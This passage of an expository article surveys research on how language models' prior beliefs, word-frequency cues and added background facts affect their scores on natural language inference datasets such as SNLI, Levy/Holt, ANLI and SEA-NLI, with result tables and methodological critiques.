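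Names seem to help the models recall what they have read. The inference from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice" remains valid if India is replaced with Helsinki and rice with Granny Smith apples. But GPT-3.5 recognized 92% of entailments with the original names, 67% with obscure replacements, and only 55% with random well-known ones, so familiar names made the new statements harder to judge. Telling the models to ignore what they already knew changed little.

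Belief can therefore raise or lower a model's score, depending on the dataset. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that believes the hypothesis will get this pair right without the premise. If the sentences are swapped, the hypothesis is still true, but belief points to the wrong label because owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. The next table separates pairs where belief points to the right label from pairs where it points to the wrong one. Its scores are scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. RTE-1 is the first of the PASCAL challenge sets.

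| Dataset | Model | Belief agrees with label | Belief conflicts with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt | LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| Levy/Holt | GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| Levy/Holt | PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| RTE-1 | LLaMA-65B | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| RTE-1 | GPT-3.5 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| RTE-1 | PaLM-540B | 87.1 | 83.4 |

The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so the random premises are better evidence that belief causes the effect. PaLM's small drop on RTE-1 shows that the effect varies by dataset.

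*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the effect of a model's prior beliefs to a hypothesis-only baseline, but notes that these beliefs come from pretraining, while annotation artifacts come from the dataset. Balancing the words in a dataset would therefore not remove the effect. SNLI should be largely unaffected, because a model can't learn from pretraining whether an unnamed man in a photo is sleeping. Datasets about real people and places are more susceptible.

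### Newer models

Recent studies have tested related effects in newer models, though not with the same random-premise design. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies passages of evidence for each question. The task is close to checking a claim against a source. They measured how much of a model's performance survived when they removed the passages:

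share kept = 100 × (score without evidence − chance) / (score with evidence − chance)

The models kept between 64% and 89%. Word cues don't explain this, because a classifier trained only on the questions got 64.5% right on the test set, slightly less than the 64.9% for always giving the most common answer. The models had most likely learned the medical facts already. That helps someone who wants an answer, but not someone who wants to know whether a particular passage supports it. Without good evidence, most of the models also tended to answer "yes", and nearly all their new errors were on questions whose correct answer was "no".

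Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, followed up another finding from the 2023 study, that models answer "entailment" more often when the verb in the hypothesis is more common than the verb in the premise. This often gives the right answer because specific verbs entail more general ones, as "whisper" entails "talk", and general verbs tend to be more common. In WordNet, the more general verb is about three times as frequent on average.

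Cheng and colleagues split Levy/Holt into pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that go against it. They then fine-tuned each model on entailment graphs, a set of logically valid inferences that contradict real facts. Scores are area under the curve (AUC), where higher is better.

| Model | Follows pattern, before | Follows pattern, after | Against pattern, before | Against pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
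| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the three smaller models' scores a lot on pairs that follow the pattern, but hardly changed them on the others. Word frequency seems to serve as a rough substitute for knowing which of two words is more general. WordNet records directly which word is more general, so it might help on the pairs where frequency misleads, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

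### Current scores

Newer models hold far more knowledge than BERT, but they don't always score higher on the old datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models in 2026, and all except Grok 4.7 answered without reasoning first. The ANLI figures are averages over its three test sets.

| Model | MultiNLI, matched (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
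| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |

The list leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, and Grok's scores come from the first 400 pairs of each task. Surprisingly, though, several large models did worse on MultiNLI than the original BERT, and Grok did better on ANLI, which was supposed to be harder.

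The results on SNLI are similar. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, measured 69.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 76.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a sample of 2,000 pairs. Román Jaimes's small ELECTRA network scored 89.4% after training on SNLI and 61.6% when trained on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa had reached 70%, slightly more than Llama scored with both sentences. Ignatev and colleagues also observe that prompted models remain less accurate than those fine-tuned on the task.

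Fine-tuned models can learn a dataset's labeling rules as well as its cues, which gives them a further advantage. On SNLI, gpt-oss-120b got 96% of neutral pairs right but only 48% of contradictions. The prompt left out the rule that both sentences describe the same event, and without it many of SNLI's contradictions are neutral. A model can therefore score low because it doesn't know the labeling rules rather than because it lacks facts about the world.

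Another result supports this reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and kept only those whose labels volunteers had confirmed. All eight models got at least 93% of them right. But the researchers removed any pairs that volunteers flagged as needing outside knowledge, so the test measures inference more than knowledge.

Results on the new pairs also show that models with plenty of knowledge can still use cues. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. When all nouns were removed, the eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes cue words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept less of that performance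 on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%).

The models can't have memorized these pairs, so cues are the most likely explanation. But the two sets differ in other ways. For example, the hypotheses written to avoid cues are longer, and most pairs had only one volunteer's label.

### Writing the facts into the prompt

A large model might have learned a fact and still not apply it. To test whether reminders help, Jayaweera and colleagues had each model write a general statement relevant to a sentence pair, then gave it that statement along with the pair. In one example, the premise describes someone resting above a metro entrance, and the hypothesis places someone near a metro station. The model first answered "neutral", but changed its answer to the correct label, "entailment", when given the statement that a person near a metro entrance is likely to be near a metro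 station.

They also tried using only the statements that another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated as very helpful.

| Dataset | Model | No statement (%) | Always added (%) | Added selectively (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Llama-3.1-70B | 69.5 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| SNLI | gpt-oss-120b | 76.8 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| ANLI | Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| ANLI | gpt-oss-120b | 68.6 | 66.8 | 73.5 |

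Always adding a statement helped in two cases and hurt in two. It made the models less likely to answer "neutral", which sometimes led to errors. In one SNLI pair, a woman is helping a girl with an experiment, and the hypothesis is that they are mother and child. The model wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, then wrongly answered "entailment".

The selective gains of 3.9 to 8.5 points depend on ratings from a judge whose prompt included the correct label. A judge given the label "neutral" can rate the statement about mothers low, and the system then falls back on its original answer. The ratings therefore leak information about the label. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in practice. A fair test would hide the label from the judge.

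The "always added" column is a better guide to the effect of reminders, though the two prompts differed in other ways. For instance, the model had to explain its answer when it wasn't given a statement. The models generated the statements themselves, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model receives a fact it has never learned.

### Facts that a model may not know

Southeast Asian culture is a better test of missing knowledge because it appears less often in most models' training text. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, June 2026) contains 2,160 sentence pairs about eight countries, each in English and a local language. In one pair, the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. A model's prior belief about the hypothesis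 wouldn't help it choose the label, because Dan is invented.

GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs from Wikipedia topics, and 27 native speakers reviewed them. The researchers removed any pair that either a word-counting classifier or DeBERTa labeled correctly, then had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rejected pairs and tested them again. About 2% passed the first round and became the 1,443 "normal" pairs, and rewritten pairs became the 717 "hard" pairs.

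In English, seventeen models averaged F1 scores of 84.1 on the normal pairs and 70.9 on the hard ones. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute most failures to missing cultural knowledge, because models often got a pair wrong in both languages. But a pair can also be difficult in both languages because its label is debatable. Selecting the few pairs that DeBERTa gets wrong would tend to pick out pairs like this, although the native speakers corrected some of the labels.

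In a more direct test of added knowledge, they gave Google's Gemma-3-27B a short summary of the topic and compared its F1 score with its score when the prompt only named the culture.

| Pairs | Language | Culture named | With summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | English | 87.9 | 91.5 | +3.5 |
| Normal | Local | 87.1 | 90.0 | +2.9 |
| Hard | English | 76.0 | 78.2 | +2.1 |
| Hard | Local | 76.4 | 77.6 | +1.2 |

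These gains are larger than most of those on SNLI, so added knowledge can still help a large pretrained model when the subject is unfamiliar. However, the test favored added knowledge because GPT-5.2 had used summaries of the same topics to write the pairs. A system that had to find the right article would probably gain less. The summaries also helped less on the hard pairs, which were supposed to require more cultural knowledge. Either the summaries lacked the necessary facts, or something other than cultural knowledge made those pairs hard.

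It is also uncertain how many cues the dataset contains. The hypothesis-only scores, all below 30%, came from prompting Gemma models without training them on the dataset, so the models had no opportunity to learn that GPT-5.2 prefers certain words for contradictions. Trained classifiers can learn such preferences, as Proebsting and Poliak found with other hypotheses written by language models. The filtering probably removed some of these cues from SEA-NLI, but Chomphooyod and colleagues report no score for a trained hypothesis-only classifier on the final pairs.

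Simple rules beat the prompted models. One rule ranks hypotheses by length, labeling the longest entailment and the shortest neutral. Without using the premise's content, it got an F1 score of 39 on the normal pairs and 54 on the hard ones. The score on the hard pairs is partly due to their large share of entailments. A rule based on word overlap between the premise and hypothesis scored 54 on the normal pairs.

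A proper check would be to train a classifier on nine-tenths of the hypotheses and test it on the rest, keeping all hypotheses for the same premise in the same split. But with only 2,160 pairs, a low score would not rule out cues.
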